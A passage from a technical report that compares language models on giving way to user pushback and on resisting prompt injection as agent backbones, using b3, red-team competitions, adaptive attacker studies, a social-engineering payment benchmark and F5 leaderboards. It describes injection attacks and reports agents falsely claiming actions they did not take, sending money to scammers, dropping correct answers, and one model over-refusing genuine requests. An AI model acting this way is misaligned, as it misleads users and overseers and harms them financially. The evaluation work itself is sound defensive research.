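| Qwen-3 | 89.9% | 95.0% | 20% | 85.4% |
| Grok-3 | 85.3% | 97.7% | 7% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.9% | 89.9% | 40% | 82.6% |
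| Claude-4.5 | 94.9% | 86.3% | 52% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6% | 98.9% | 6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.3% | 96.3% | 13% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o (baseline) | 78.1% | 91.3% | not reported | 71.3% |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts and rates. The final column shows only the first term of the formula, $A(1-c)$. It omits the second term because the study included no challenges to wrong answers, so there is no value for $r$.

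Claude-4.5 was the most accurate of the nine reasoning models before the pushback but ranked seventh after it. GPT-5.1 kept the largest share of its correct answers but ranked eighth, so neither initial accuracy nor stability is a good guide on its own. The lowest-ranked models are close enough that accounting for their correction rates could change their order. All nine models now have successors, so the table is more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a shortlist.

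Differences in question difficulty cannot explain most of Claude's result. A more accurate model is challenged on harder questions because it gets more of them right in the first place. But GPT-5.1 missed only 122 questions, so at most 122 of the 347 answers Claude changed were on questions GPT-5.1 had missed.

Claude's capitulation rate is 52% if one counts every right answer it ever abandoned, but 14% when averaged over turns. The rates differ because the most common pattern in all nine models was to give a wrong answer for at least two turns and then return to the right one. Real users may stop arguing as soon as the model agrees with them, and for those users the higher figure is the relevant one because they never see the model correct itself.

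### What makes a model give way

Li and colleagues sort the failures into five types:

- Self-doubt (338 cases) follows simple questioning or disagreement.
- Social conformity (337) follows appeals to expertise, to majority opinion or to a supposed agreement.
- Emotional susceptibility (278) follows reproach or rudeness.
- Suggestion hijacking (155) follows a specific wrong answer.
- Reasoning fatigue (239) describes conversations in which the model swings back and forth.

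The paper reports that self-doubt and social conformity make up half of all failures, but their share is 61% once double counting is removed. The four failure types other than fatigue already add up to the 1,108 conversations in which a model changed its answer, and the fatigue count equals the number of back-and-forth conversations for every model. Fatigue is therefore a second label on conversations already counted under another type, not separate evidence that models tire.

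The failure types also largely reflect which message the user had just sent. Three of the eight messages could produce social conformity, and only one could produce suggestion hijacking. That one suggestion caused 155 failures, compared with an average of 169 for each expression of doubt and 112 for each social appeal. Proposing a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge against every model, while claiming to be an expert was the least effective against most of them. False authority may work better with references. Among the older models tested in *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), rebuttals with citations were the most effective at turning right answers into wrong ones.

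The wording of a test can decide how models rank, because different models give way to different kinds of pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), eleven commercial models judged short moral stories and then received one line of pushback. Each trial had a matching control without that line, to separate the effect of the pushback from ordinary variation in the replies. Some lines asserted the opposite verdict and others only disputed the answer. Across ten of the models, the rankings from the two kinds had an average correlation of −0.01. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than in the control when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more often under a mild dispute. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points, respectively. A developer whose users tend to say "I think it's B" therefore needs a different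 test from one whose users tend to say "that looks wrong".

### Longer arguments

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-nano, which have since been superseded, in ten-turn conversations. After answering each of nearly 3,000 mathematics questions, the model received the same short message nine times, whether or not its first answer was right. Repeating "You are wrong" lowered accuracy from 41.0% to as little as 29.1% for Gemini and from 31.5% to as little as 19.1% for GPT. Repeating "Are you sure?" lowered each model's accuracy by about 5 points. Gemini's accuracy moved by less than 3 points when the question was repeated without any challenge, so the length of the conversation does not explain the drop.

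On a much harder test, where GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% accuracy, the same challenges raised its accuracy by around 2 points. The formula accounts for this gain because a model that is nearly always wrong has far more wrong answers to correct than right answers to abandon.

He and colleagues also apply the formula over and over, feeding each turn's accuracy into the next. If $c$ and $r$ never change, accuracy approaches

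$$\frac{r}{r+c}$$

wherever it started. This is the same quantity as Lee's break-even point. For the two models in the example, it is 14% and 50%. The method predicted accuracy at the tenth turn to within 4 points when the challenge was "Think again". The long-run value is still an extrapolation. For Gemini under "Are you sure?" it was 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy anyone observed in ten turns was 36.4%. A model that has dropped a right answer is also probably likelier to return to it than to find one it never had, and a single value of $r$ ignores that.

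Newer models have been tested against longer and more flexible arguments. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to play a mistaken user, who adapted each message to the last reply for up to 25 turns. Each conversation began with one of 200 questions, half resting on a false premise and half on a stereotype. The table gives the share of conversations in which the model had asserted the false claim as its own view or had failed to state the correct position at the start.

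| Model | False premise, by turn 5 | False premise, by turn 25 | Stereotype, by turn 5 | Stereotype, by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Lack of knowledge at the start accounts for only 2 to 8 points of the false-premise figures and none of the stereotype figures. Each conversation ended the first time the model gave in, so these rates resemble the "at least once" column above and don't show whether a model would have recovered. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, so its own result is less certain than the others.

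A five-turn test would have missed much of the failure, and GPT-5.6 Terra would have scored perfectly on stereotypes. Fixed scripts miss even more failures. When Tang and colleagues replaced the adaptive user with prewritten messages, DeepSeek's collapse rate on false premises by turn 5 fell from 50% to 20%. The eight scripted challenges in the study of reasoning models therefore probably understate what a determined user could achieve.

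### Whether reasoning or confidence protects

Eight of the nine reasoning models were more consistent than GPT-4o on a score that penalises early failures most. The differences were modest, at 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations. GPT-4o is also an older model, so something other than reasoning may have caused the differences. On the simple average over eight turns, Claude-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4o.

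*SPINE* allows a closer comparison because it includes two versions of the small open model Olmo-3-7B that differ in their later training. The reasoning version collapsed about as often as the ordinary one on false premises (88% against 90% by turn 25) and more often on stereotypes (62% against 44%). However, an earlier paper, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), reported that reasoning versions reduced yielding by up to 21.6% within a model family. Reasoning may help some models, but a developer cannot assume that it will.

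A model can also reach the right answer in its reasoning and then not give it. Tang and colleagues read the intermediate reasoning from the point where models gave in, and found that it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of question.

High confidence offers a model only weak protection against pushback. Li and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. The scores clustered around 93.5% and barely differed between right and wrong answers. Models abandoned 9.3% of the correct answers in the least confident third and 6.2% of those in the most confident third, a difference of about six answers. The researchers then wrote the scores into the conversation, which had helped older models keep their correct answers. GPT-5.1 kept 98.5% of its correct answers without the scores, about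 98.3% with them, and 98.9% when random numbers replaced them. With so little room for improvement, these differences are too small to show that random numbers help, but they suggest that the real scores carried no useful information.

Asking a model the same question many times may help show which of its answers are likely to change under pushback. Huang and Zhang found that a fairly confident opposing opinion moved models about 40 points more on questions they had answered inconsistently than on questions they had answered the same way every time. But in the most easily swayed models, the consistently answered questions still accounted for about half of the total movement because there were so many of them.

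### Attacks on knowledge and on scientific consensus

Some users dispute the model's right to hold any answer. Au and Noronha (2026) call this "epistemic attack" in *Beyond Social Pressure* and test models against it with 90 questions on facts, ethics, safety, social norms and the model's description of itself. One challenge is that nobody can justifiably assert anything, and another is that a model without a lasting self is not bound by what it said earlier. Each model answers first without pressure, then after a single challenge, and finally in a four-turn dialogue that includes a further counter-argument.

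Nemotron 3 Super 120B, an open model from Nvidia, gave way least often to the single challenge, at 23.3% on the original questions and 23.6% on a larger set that included rewordings. Ministral 8B gave way 86.7% of the time. The researchers tested four of the models in the longer dialogue, and Nemotron did worst. Its position weakened further on 31.6% of items and recovered on 11.8%. Llama 3.3 70B weakened on 10.7% and recovered on 47.0%, and Mistral Small 3.1 weakened on 5.3% and recovered on 50.9%.

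This reversal occurs partly because a model that has held firm on three-quarters of the items has more positions left to lose and fewer to recover. Nemotron lost at most about 41% of the positions it still held, close to the roughly 45% for Qwen 3 32B, although Llama and Mistral still did clearly better. By the end, Nemotron had fully or partly given way on at least 31.6% of items, so its single-challenge score overstated its resistance.

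The labels are also uncertain. In 77.6% of cases, the judge model agreed with a human on whether a model had given way, and two humans agreed with each other in 70%. Many of the questions have no settled answer, so giving way on them is not always an error, and the rates of giving way should not be used as $c$ in the accuracy formula.

Models hold their position better on questions of scientific consensus. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested how three small, older-generation open models treat climate change, vaccine safety and evolution when the user sounds sceptical. In single-turn tests, none of them responded by presenting settled science as one view among several. Llama-3.1-8B asserted the consensus on climate change almost three times as often to a sceptical user as to a neutral one, Qwen2.5-7B softened its tone but kept its position, and Mistral-7B hardly changed.

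Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, Llama's average firmness barely moved, from 2.63 to 2.54, but its statements of fact weakened by 0.38 while its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50. A single overall score would have missed the loss of accuracy on facts. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became slightly less assertive when the user was sceptical, even within one turn.

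Mistral may have held steady because it mostly failed to register the user's scepticism, rather than because it resisted it. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was sceptical. They were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral. Mistral did react once the pressure built up over several turns, so a good single-turn score did not guarantee that it would stay steady later.

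### When the user is right

A model can reach a capitulation rate of zero by never changing an answer. In one of Lee's experiments, OLMo-2 7B had to answer again without room to reason, and it kept every answer, right or wrong. A test that challenges only right answers would have ranked it first, even though users could never have corrected its wrong answers.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it resist valid corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models with either bare pressure or a reference note containing real evidence. After being trained to resist pressure, Llama-3.1-8B yielded to it 33 points less often on a fact-checking test, but was also about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown the evidence. Training for both goals, resisting pressure and updating on evidence,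 reduced this conflict but did not remove it. Before any of this training, all four models were less likely to accept the same note when the user presented it as a personal opinion.

Some models respond to pushback by checking the answer again, which is the better behaviour. When Huang and Zhang challenged models' answers to arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 redid the calculation and abandoned wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. If we measured only how often each model changed its answer, we would count both as yielding. Sinha (2026) likewise finds in *SycoBench-600* that a model willing to update its answers does not necessarily do so selectively.

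*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a two-sided test of current models, although it covers one narrow subject and a single turn. Thirteen models received 200 problems about the forces in trusses, the triangular frameworks that hold up bridges and roofs, and then checked students' solutions. Some solutions were correct, but the student insisted they were wrong. Others contained a real error. Every model found at least 90% of the errors. But on problems the models had solved themselves, the rate at which they rejected correct work ranged from 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash).

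Skill at solving the problems did not reliably predict how often a model confirmed correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78.0% of the correct solutions, while Claude Fable 5.1 solved 86.0% and confirmed 92.5%. The study did not include neutral questions about correct solutions, so some of the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault.

A fair test should challenge both right and wrong answers, and some of the challenges should contain real evidence. It should report separately how often the model gives up a right answer when challenged without evidence, how often it corrects a wrong answer when challenged without evidence, and how often it corrects one when given evidence. It also needs a control without pushback, because some answers change on their own.

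## How models rank as the core of tool-using agents

An agent works through a task in steps. At each step, its software sends a language model, called the agent's backbone model, the instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. The model replies with text or a request to use a tool, such as one that sends an email. An attacker who manipulates the model can make the agent send a payment or leak a file, as well as give a bad answer, and can often do so without talking to the model. Most of the tests below therefore focus on prompt injection.

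### How b3 tests a single step

Lakera, a guardrail vendor, developed the b3 benchmark with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) describes how b3 is built from "threat snapshots", each of which records one moment of an agent's run. Because the model's next output depends only on its current input, a tester can store that input, insert an attack where a real attacker could have placed one, and call the model once, without building the rest of the agent.

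In one snapshot, a travel assistant has fetched several web pages and is about to write a seven-day itinerary for Armenia. One of the pages is malicious, and the attacker wants the itinerary to include a phishing link. The other nine applications include a cycling coach with secret instructions, a code reviewer that reads a poisoned rules file, and a legal assistant that retrieves court filings. The attacker types to the agent directly in four of the ten, while the attack arrives in material that the agent reads in the other six.

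Each application has three defence levels, which makes 30 snapshots. The first level has minimal security instructions. The second has stricter instructions and, where relevant, additional harmless material around the attack. The third uses the first level's defences and adds a check in which the model judges whether its own output breaks the rules. According to Lakera's *The Enterprise Playbook for Agentic AI Security*, an output that fails this check scores zero for the attacker.

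The attacks came from an online game. Its 947 players each faced one of seven models, assigned at random, and could keep trying after seeing their scores. They wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers sent every successful attack to all seven models. For each of the 10 applications at each of the three levels, they kept the seven attacks with the highest average score, for a total of 210.

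Every model under test then faces its application's 21 attacks at each of the three levels, five times each, which gives 3,150 scored outputs. The vulnerability score is their average:

$$V(m) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,\ell)\in T}\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{a\in A_i}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}s_k(a,i,\ell)$$

Here $m$ is the model, $T$ is the set of snapshots (application $i$ at level $\ell$), $A_i$ is the set of attacks on application $i$, $N$ is 5, and $s_k$ is the score of the $k$-th repetition, between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better. The score gives partial credit, so it is not an attack success rate. For example, an output that leaks half of the cycling coach's secret instructions scores about 0.44.

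Bazinska and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They randomly resample the recorded scores for each attack, recompute $V$, repeat this many times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. This interval covers the randomness in a model's replies, but not the choice of attacks or applications. To check that choice, the researchers had another model rewrite the attacks for ten new applications, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original. When the model rewrote those attacks again to fit the original applications, the correlation fell to 0.57, and about one in ten random orderings would have matched the original at least as well. Rewriting made the attacks weaker, which probably explains part of the drop. Even so, small differences in b3 scores are not a good reason to prefer one model over another.

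### The ranking of 34 models

Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning on came first, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning on and then Haiku 4.5 with reasoning off. The table gives the scores that Bazinska and colleagues report for other models, all with reasoning on.

| Vulnerability score | Models |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | Grok 4 |
| 0.25 | Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 Fast |
| 0.27–0.29 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
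| 0.31 | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 Mini |
| 0.34–0.36 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 0.38–0.40 | GPT-5 Nano, o4-mini |
| 0.44–0.45 | GPT-OSS 120B, GPT-OSS 20B |
| 0.47–0.48 | DeepSeek R1, Magistral Medium |
| 0.50–0.53 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.5-Air, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| 0.59 | Qwen3-32B |

These models date from 2025 and most have successors, so the patterns are now more useful than the exact order. For example, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast did well on b3, while Grok 4.1 Fast had some of the worst results in Cisco's jailbreak tests. These are different versions, but the contrast suggests that a vendor's models can resist injected instructions and still readily produce forbidden content. Only one of b3's ten applications, a mental-health chatbot that the attacker tries to make swear, tests for such content.

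Larger models were no more secure than smaller ones from the same family when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, size helped a little, mostly between the smallest versions and the next size up. Closed models generally did better than open-weight ones, but the comparison is not quite fair because a vendor's endpoint may include guardrails that an open-weight model lacks. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2 Thinking, still beat GPT-5.1 with reasoning off.

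Models that scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index of agent ability tended to be more secure. But the two most capable models tested, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only 8th and 14th for security, while Haiku 4.5 was more secure than its capability would suggest.

The ranking also depends on the type of task. b3 sorts tasks into six types by whether the attack comes from the user (direct) or from other material (indirect), and whether it targets the model's message, its use of tools, or both. The best and worst models differed between types, whereas Haiku 4.5 came first at every defence level. For an application that reads outside documents but accepts no messages from strangers, the scores for indirect attacks are more relevant than the overall ranking.

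### Whether one step is enough

Bazinska and colleagues argue that single steps suffice for a comparison because a model that is weak in one step will also be weak over many. That inference is sound, since an attacker with more steps can always start with the one that works. The score is therefore a lower bound on the risk, and a developer can use a bad b3 score to reject a model. But a good score doesn't show that a model will resist attacks over many steps, which a developer needs to know when choosing one. GPT-5.4, for instance, did very well on Cisco's single-turn prompts and much less well in conversation.

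The paper also proposes covering longer attacks by splitting each one into a chain of snapshots and taking the lowest vulnerability score in the chain as a lower bound on the risk. For a single run through the chain, however, the lowest score is an upper bound. If each of three steps succeeds half the time once the previous one has worked, the lowest score is 0.5, but the whole chain succeeds only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. The lowest score understates the risk only if the attacker can retry steps or find other routes.

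Two public competitions have tested agents against attackers who keep trying. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on one in which the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute invited people to attack agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Almost 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attempts in a month, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for those typed to it directly. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% for hidden attacks and 4.2% for direct ones.

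The researchers then ran 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. The models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. A large difference between two models after one attempt may therefore be a poor predictor of which of them a patient attacker can eventually break, though it still gives some indication of how long the attacker will need.

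Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. The ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable.

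Here the gap between the best and worst models remained even after thousands of attempts. Opus 4.5 had failed in 13 of 37 scenarios after about 12,000 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed in all 37 after about 19,600. The Claude models also ranked in a different order than on b3. Haiku 4.5 was the weakest of the three, with an attack success rate of 1.3% compared with 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5, even though it was the only one with reasoning on.

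The overall attack success rate also varied by kind of agent. It was 4.8% for agents that call tools, 3.1% for those that operate a computer through screenshots, and 2.5% for coding agents. But attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded nearly twice as often when it operated a computer (16.2%) as when it called tools (8.9%).

Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper, and developers of the ranked models helped sponsor the competition. But participants saw only scrambled model names, so they could not easily favour a sponsor. Each attempt gave the attacker a single message and the agent a single turn, so the results cover repeated attempts but not multi-turn attacks, which is an important limit for this report. Gray Swan has since rerun the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

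In both competitions, capability predicted resistance less well than in b3. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between ASR and scores on a science test. With only 13 models, that could easily be due to chance. They conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

### Conflicting evidence on reasoning

Switching reasoning on lowered the b3 vulnerability scores of most models that offer the choice, but two of the smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 Nano, became more vulnerable. Bazinska and colleagues point out that this contradicts the 2025 competition, where Zou and colleagues called the evidence inconclusive. In the competition data, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet only marginally more robust, longer reasoning barely helped o3-mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was no more robust than Gemini models without reasoning.

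b3 provides the better comparison, because it tests many models with the setting on and off against the same attacks. Zou and colleagues had only one such pair. Their o3-mini comparison varied the amount of reasoning, and their Gemini comparison involved different models. Their test also left less room for an improvement to show. If ten attempts are enough to break almost every scenario, a model that resists each attempt slightly better will still end up with nearly the same score.

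Later evidence points the same way as b3, but there is little of it. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks from their competition, 30% worked on Kimi K2 Thinking and 35% on the standard Kimi K2. The two models have separate weights, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. The most effective strategy in the competition was to imitate the model's own reasoning, but most of the models had reasoning switched off, so nobody yet knows how well that strategy works on models that do reason. Reasoning probably gives all but the smallest models some extra protection against injected instructions, but a developer should measure the effect before paying for it.

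### Attackers that learn between attempts

The b3 attacks are fixed, not adapted to the model under test. *Adaptive Adversaries*, the study mentioned earlier in which only the attacker has a memory of earlier replies, measures what adaptation adds. It uses Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. Each of the nine pairings fought five battles in each of 21 scenarios, for a total of 945. A battle ended at the first successful attack or after 15 rounds. The defenders' outputs described actions such as approving an expense, but no tool carried them out.

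| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The figures for 15 rounds come from the current version of the paper and are slightly lower than the 8.3–19.0% quoted earlier. A test that stopped after the first round would have found almost no difference between the three models.

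The 14% calculated earlier for plain repetition, at a 1% success rate per round, is close to Gemini's result. No first-round attack succeeded against the other two models, but with 315 battles each, their true first-round success rate could still be nearly 1%.

The timing of the successes, however, suggests that attackers learned from the models' replies rather than just repeating independent attempts. Across all three models, there were 3 successes in the first round, 32 in the next two, and 73 in the remaining twelve. If the attempts had been independent, the first round should have produced at least as many successes as any later one. Instead, the success rate jumped as soon as the attacker had seen a reply. Some attackers may have opened with a harmless probe, but they would still have been using the reply to learn.

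A separate experiment tested repetition directly on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is clear even without them. In these scenarios at least, learning from earlier attempts explains most of the attackers' success.

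The researchers also gave the defender a memory, which turned the repeated attempts into one continuous conversation. The ASR fell from 57.4% to 31.5% with the same attacker instructions, and to 14.8% when the researchers told the attacker to expect a defender with a memory. Long conversations therefore don't always make models easier to manipulate. Almost all of the drop to 31.5% came from one scenario, in which the agent extracts tasks from meeting notes. The attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18 in that scenario, but only from 18 to 16 in the other two combined. Seeing earlier attempts seems to help a model recognise some attacks but not others, and an application that starts every request afresh loses this benefit.

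Opus 4.6 and Gemini had opposite weaknesses. In a follow-up with 60 battles per model and scenario, Opus revealed a previous user's password in 30 battles, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. But when an attacker posing as an author added forged review scores to a paper's rebuttal, Gemini accepted the paper in 26 battles, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. A developer who knows which of these failures would do more damage can learn more from these results than from the overall order. That order is also uncertain, because the difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 in the main test could be chance, and it reversed when the researchers used a broader check for leaked information.

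Adding one paragraph to the defender's instructions also reduced successful attacks across six scenarios from 110 to 70 out of 270. The paragraph told the defender to trust the original material over later additions that contradict it. The forged review scores stopped working altogether, as did a similar attack in which the attacker claimed to be in charge of a game, but the password leak was just as common as before. Gemini benefited most, with failures falling from 58 to 27. Failures fell from 28 to 24 for GPT-5.4 and from 24 to 19 for Opus. In a small check with ordinary requests, the paragraph did not make the models less helpful.

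The software around the model can matter as much as the choice of model. In a related contest, every team used GPT-OSS 20B as the underlying model but wrote its own defences, and the attack success rate ranged from 5.7% to 32.2%.

Fixed attacks also transfer poorly between models. When the researchers replayed successful sequences of messages, 67% of trials succeeded against the model that had originally failed, but only 12% succeeded against the other two. The b3 attacks are more general because the selection favoured attacks that worked on several models. Even so, a model's b3 score probably understates what an attacker could achieve by studying that model.

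### Measuring money lost

Real scams often start with a small request. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether agents fall for this kind of social engineering. The attacker pretends to be someone the user knows, such as a mother at the hospital, and first asks for a parking fee, then works up to a large deposit. The agent can use more than 30 simulated applications, including banking and messaging apps. The benchmark records which tools the agent uses and how much money leaves the account. An attack succeeds if the agent makes an unauthorised payment or gives away sensitive information.

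There are 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English. In half of them, the agent can check the attacker's story, for example by calling a relative. In a quarter, the agent can't reach anyone, and in the last quarter, the attacker's accomplices answer. Another version of each task adds a prompt injection to the attacker's messages.

| Model | ASR, Chinese | Average loss per task, Chinese | ASR, Chinese with injection | ASR, English | Genuine requests refused, Chinese |
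|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | ¥67 | 42.5% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | ¥53 | 68.8% | 43.1% | 45.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | ¥142 | 15.6% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 36.2% | ¥864 | 66.2% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | ¥1,207 | 48.8% | 38.8% | 5.0% |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 58.1% | ¥1,413 | 70.6% | 39.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | ¥1,932 | 56.2% | 53.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 | 75.0% | ¥1,737 | 82.5% | 72.5% | 5.0% |
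| Qwen3.6-Plus | 75.6% | ¥3,094 | 76.9% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Seed 2.0 | 79.4% | ¥2,739 | 85.6% | 94.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | ¥3,536 | 86.2% | 90.0% | 0% |

The ranking near the top depended on the language of the test. GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead of Gemini 3.1 in Chinese but slightly behind it in English, where the four best models are too close to separate with 160 tasks. Of the ten models tested in both languages, the same five ranked highest in each. A buyer can use the results in either language to rule out the weakest models, but should test the leading ones in the language of the application.

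Adding a prompt injection made GPT-5.4 almost four times as likely to fail, but made Opus 4.6 less likely to fail. Opus apparently detected the injected text and treated the whole conversation as more suspect. Six of the 11 models failed more often with the injection but lost less money, because the injected text cut short the attacker's gradual build-up. Ranking models by attack success rate (ASR) can therefore produce a different order from ranking them by losses.

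The agents rarely checked a story even when they could. DeepSeek v4 checked the most, about 32% of the claims it could have verified, and still failed three-quarters of the tasks. In one case it contacted all five available sources, all controlled by the scammer, and then sent $6,550 in six payments. Agents also claimed to have done things they had not, such as calling the police. Opus 4.6 made 195 such false claims in the Chinese tasks and GPT-6 made 54.

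Part of GPT-5.4's good result in Chinese came from refusing too much. It refused 45.0% of reasonable requests from real contacts and completed only 27.5%. Adding five security rules to its instructions cut its ASR from 18.1% to 0.6%, but refusals of genuine requests rose to 55.0%. Even with the rules, its ASR was 45.0% when the attacker added an injection. The same rules worked better for GLM-5, whose ASR fell from 61.8% to 36.9% while it still completed 90% of genuine requests.

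GPT-5.4 also played the attacker in every test, which may have affected its score as a defender. The attacker stopped after five refusals in a row, so the results don't show how the models would respond to a more persistent attacker.

### F5's two scores

F5's leaderboards give each model two security scores out of 100, where higher is better. F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) describes one of them, the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI), as a measure of resistance to common jailbreaks and prompt injections. Unlike an ordinary attack success rate, CASI accounts for how serious and complex each attack is and how much computing power the easiest successful attack needs. It is essentially a static test, although F5 regularly adds new attacks.

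The Agentic Resistance Score (ARS) measures how well a system resists teams of automated attackers that adapt as they go. It combines how sophisticated an attacker must be to succeed, how long the system lasts, and how much a failed attack reveals that could help the next one. The last component is unusual, but the results of *Adaptive Adversaries* suggest that it is worth measuring. F5 also publishes scores that combine security with cost and performance.

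The two scores often agree, but not always. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* list the top ten models on each score every month. From March to July 2026, seven or eight models appeared on both lists each month, and the rank correlation between their positions on the two lists ranged from 0.52 to 0.96. The correlations exclude models that made only one list.

In the April lists, GPT-5.4 had a higher CASI score (94.4) than the cheaper GPT-5.4 Mini (90.0) and Nano (89.3), but a lower ARS (85.7, compared with 91.9 and 87.2). Cisco likewise found GPT-5.4 stronger than Mini and Nano against single prompts but weaker against multi-turn attacks. Two vendors got the same result with different methods, so it is probably a real property of these models. It is also a reason to give ARS more weight than CASI when the attacker can persist.

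As with AgentHarm, a good score can reflect a lack of ability. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, ranked seventh in August 2026 with a score of 86.1, but its average on F5's performance tests was 4.9%, the lowest on the list.

The August lists had only four models in common, too few for a useful comparison. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were in the top ten for CASI but not for ARS. This may reflect which models F5 tested rather than a weakness against persistent attacks. Sonnet 5 had led the ARS list in July with 98.3, well above August's top score of 92.3, so F5 more likely left it out of the August test than found a sudden large drop in its score. F5 may not have tested the other three for ARS at all.

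## Testing candidate models on the application's own threats

Public tests use attackers, goals and budgets that somebody else chose. A developer can learn more by testing a few candidate models against the attacks the application is likely to face. This involves describing the threats, drawing up a shortlist of models, keeping everything except the model the same, and deciding how many conversations to run.

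### Describing the threats

Suppose an online shop is choosing a model for its customer-support agent. The agent answers questions about deliveries and returns, looks up orders, and can issue refunds of up to $200 without staff approval. A chat closes after 20 turns, and a customer can open up to three chats about each order.

The threat snapshots behind the b3 benchmark can also help with planning. Bazinska and colleagues suggest listing every way an attacker can get text to the model and every goal an attacker might have, then writing a snapshot for each combination that makes sense. They sort the goals into six groups: stealing data, planting content, manipulating the agent's decisions, putting the agent out of service, misusing its tools or the wider system, and making it break content rules. For the shop, the list might begin like this:

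| Who writes the text | How it reaches the model | What they want | Tries | Cost of one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Chat | A refund the policy excludes | Three chats of 20 turns per order | Up to $200 |
| Customer | Delivery note stored with the order | The same refund, without arguing for it | One note per order | Up to $200 |
| Outsider | Email that the agent reads | Another customer's address and orders | Unlimited | Legal costs and lost trust |
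| Prankster | Chat | An offensive reply to post online | Unlimited | Embarrassment |

The first row includes honest customers who have misread the returns policy, because a refund they talk the agent into costs the shop as much as one obtained by an attacker. The number of tries depends on the attacker. Someone who can register new accounts is not limited to three chats, so the shop has to decide whether to test against that person too.

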